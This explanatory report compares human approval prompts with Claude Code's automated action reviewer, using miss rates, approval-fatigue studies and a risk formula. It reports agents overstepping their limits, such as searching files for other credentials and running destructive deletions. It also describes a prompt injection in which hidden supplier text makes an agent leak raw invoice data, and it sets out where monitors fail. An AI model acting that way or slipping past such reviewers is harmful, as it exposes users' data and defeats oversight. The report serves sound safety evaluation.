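*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

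They tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
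| The same facts, plus a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly seems to help, but the benefit of the added sentence is less certain. After adjustment, it improved on the full log by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers' job was also unusually easy in one respect, because they had nothing to do but review and half the actions were harmful. Even so, those with the best screen approved about a quarter of the harmful actions.

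### Claude Code's move to automatic review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command. Users who found this tiresome could write rules that allowed certain commands, turn on a sandbox, or bypass the checks. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic previewed auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became available to all users on July 10 and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. Anthropic still starts some organizations' sessions in Manual mode, where a person approves actions.

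Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, puts the share at 97%. Neither post states how many prompts Anthropic counted or over what period.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected only 3% of requests for individual permissions, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to the August post. The post also reports that in June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Many users had therefore stopped reviewing at least some commands before auto mode replaced the prompts.

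#### How the reviewer works

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, since version control can usually undo a mistake there. The reviewer checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls, so that neither can mislead it.

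A fast first stage flags anything suspicious for a slower second stage to reason about. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Anthropic lists examples of what auto mode should block. In one, an agent runs into a login error and searches through files for other tokens, much as PocketOS's agent did. (That agent ran in Cursor, so this reviewer played no part.)

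#### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dangerous action that the reviewer allows, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks.

| Published | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what its staff had asked for | 17% missed |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls from its staff's sessions | 0.4% false alarms |
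| August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 11% missed |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks designed with Apollo Research, a safety company | 12% missed before improvements, 7% after |

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

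Anthropic could have chosen a design with fewer misses but more interruptions. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless calls and raised misses to 17%. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but it can do more harm. At the Mythic Society, while Claude Code was trying to stop a runaway deletion, a safety classifier blocked it twice.

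The August figures appear to be the newest, and they include no new false-alarm rate. They also don't show that the reviewer has improved since March, because the tests were different. Only the work with Apollo compares the reviewer before and after a change.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so this test is mostly evidence about the models rather than the reviewer.

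Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

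### How well people review

The 1,053 commands in the table came from an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor with the same number of paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

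Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

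Developers may take more care with their own databases than these testers took with a practice project, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Neither easily explains a gap this wide. Even if people did three times as well on their own projects, they would catch only about 41%.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, catching between 45% and 76% of harmful actions, but they were looking for such actions. The testers were trying to get their work done and saw only one dangerous command, which is closer to daily use.

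For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

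A clearer display can also mislead reviewers about how well they are doing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking an agent's steps. With a new interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but the paper reports no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When fewer requests are safer

The expected number of harmful actions that a person approves is

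*N* × *h* × *m*

where *N* is the number of requests, *h* is the share that are harmful, and *m* is the share of those that she misses. If a filter decides which actions need a request, the harmful ones it lets through without asking have to be added.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | *N* | *h* | *m* | Harmful, approved | Harmful, never shown | Total |
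|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask about the riskiest 100; attention improves | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask about the riskiest 100; attention stays the same | 100 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The filter overlooks four; attention improves | 100 | 6% | 50% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The filter overlooks four; attention stays the same | 100 | 6% | 90% | 5.4 | 4 | 9.4 |

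Cutting the number of requests by 90% helps only if people review the remaining requests more carefully, because the same ten harmful actions are still among them. An imperfect filter offsets some of that gain by letting some harmful actions skip review.

If the filter overlooks a share *f* of the harmful actions, and the person's miss rate falls from *m* to *m*′, then fewer requests are safer when

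*f* < (*m* − *m*′) / (1 − *m*′)

If a person's miss rate falls from 90% to 50%, as in the table, the filter could miss almost 80% of the harmful actions and the result would still be better. The limit is so high because someone who misses 90% adds very little protection to begin with. For a careful person whose miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, the limit is only 11%, so a filter that missed 17%, as Anthropic's did in March, would make that person less safe. Anthropic similarly concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action.

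It is uncertain whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers did better when they had seen fewer, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no such benefit. In that experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on all 18 approved 40% of those seven. Others decided on only ten, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and they approved 46% of the seven. Some of the seven were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always a mistake.

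The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equal, though deleting a production database is far worse than overwriting a scratch file. And it assumes the agent's workload stays constant, but Anthropic says companies whose developers use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. If the agent does 25% more work at the same risk per action, the five harmful actions in the table's second row become 6.25.

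### Alternatives to constant prompting

#### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent could act without asking when someone can undo what it does, and request confirmation only before an irreversible step. People could then focus on the steps where a mistake does the most harm. This fits how people already behave, since 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

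It is difficult to know which actions are reversible because a command's text often doesn't show it. Railway, for example, made `volumeDelete` reversible by delaying the deletion, but the call looks the same as before. A web request that sends private data to a stranger can't be undone, even though it seems milder than a deletion. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show users whether they can undo an action, which would require services to supply that information.

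If the work is reversible, the agent can instead stop at checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) weighs the time spent reviewing every step against the time needed to trace and fix a mistake discovered at the end. Checkpoints suit a long report or a spreadsheet, but not a payment, because the money will have gone before the next checkpoint.

#### Reusable rules

A user can also decide in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, for sending information, for deleting things and for reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action.

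Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through only the other 15. It isn't clear why they approved so readily, though writing rules may have made them feel protected. Some of the difference could also come from recruitment, because Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended.

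"Never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 excessive actions without needing anyone's attention. But they depend on software that recognizes which tools a rule covers. When Yan used a language model to sort real tools into categories, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

Rules that users write to avoid permission prompts can be far too broad. For example, many Claude Code users had allowed every Python command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Auto mode ignores such rules so that those commands still go to the reviewer.

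#### Learned preferences

Software can also predict what a user would choose. Michael and Roesner describe one system that learns from a few of a person's earlier decisions and five that infer a policy from the request or its context. Prediction takes the least effort and can reflect differences between people, such as whether they mind sharing their location.

But clicks are poor training data if people don't read what they approve. A system that learned from Claude Code users who accept 97% of prompts might predict that they want to allow almost everything. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A refusal can be just as ambiguous, because the user may object to one command or to the whole approach. Asking the user which they mean would give the system better information, but it would add another question for them to answer.

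Predictions are also harder to correct than written rules. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### What a person's approval is worth

A person often knows things that no reviewer model has access to. Alice remembers that Northgate's bill was about €480, and she may know that the company changed printers last month. The reviewer's typical error in Anthropic's tests was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do engage when a request concerns what they want, though some of those rejections were surely about style and not safety.

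Approval also establishes who is responsible for a decision, and a model can't be held responsible in the way a person can. With SUDP, Alice's signature shows that she approved a particular payment. A two-person rule adds a colleague who can be asked why he agreed.

This argument weakens as requests multiply. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, expects users to face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. The log would then record Alice as responsible for commands she had no realistic chance to check, and the company that designed the prompts could cite her click in its defense.

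Confirmation also slows the agent down. An agent that waits for Alice can't work overnight, and if it needs her every ten seconds, it saves her little time. She may also not understand the action she is asked to confirm. In the survey, 73% of practitioners believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

The evidence therefore favors automatic review of routine commands, at least for users who would otherwise approve them without reading, but it doesn't favor removing people from the few decisions where a mistake would be severe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A request for that review has to show the consequences of the action. Grigorev, who let `terraform destroy` run, might have stopped if a request had named his production database.
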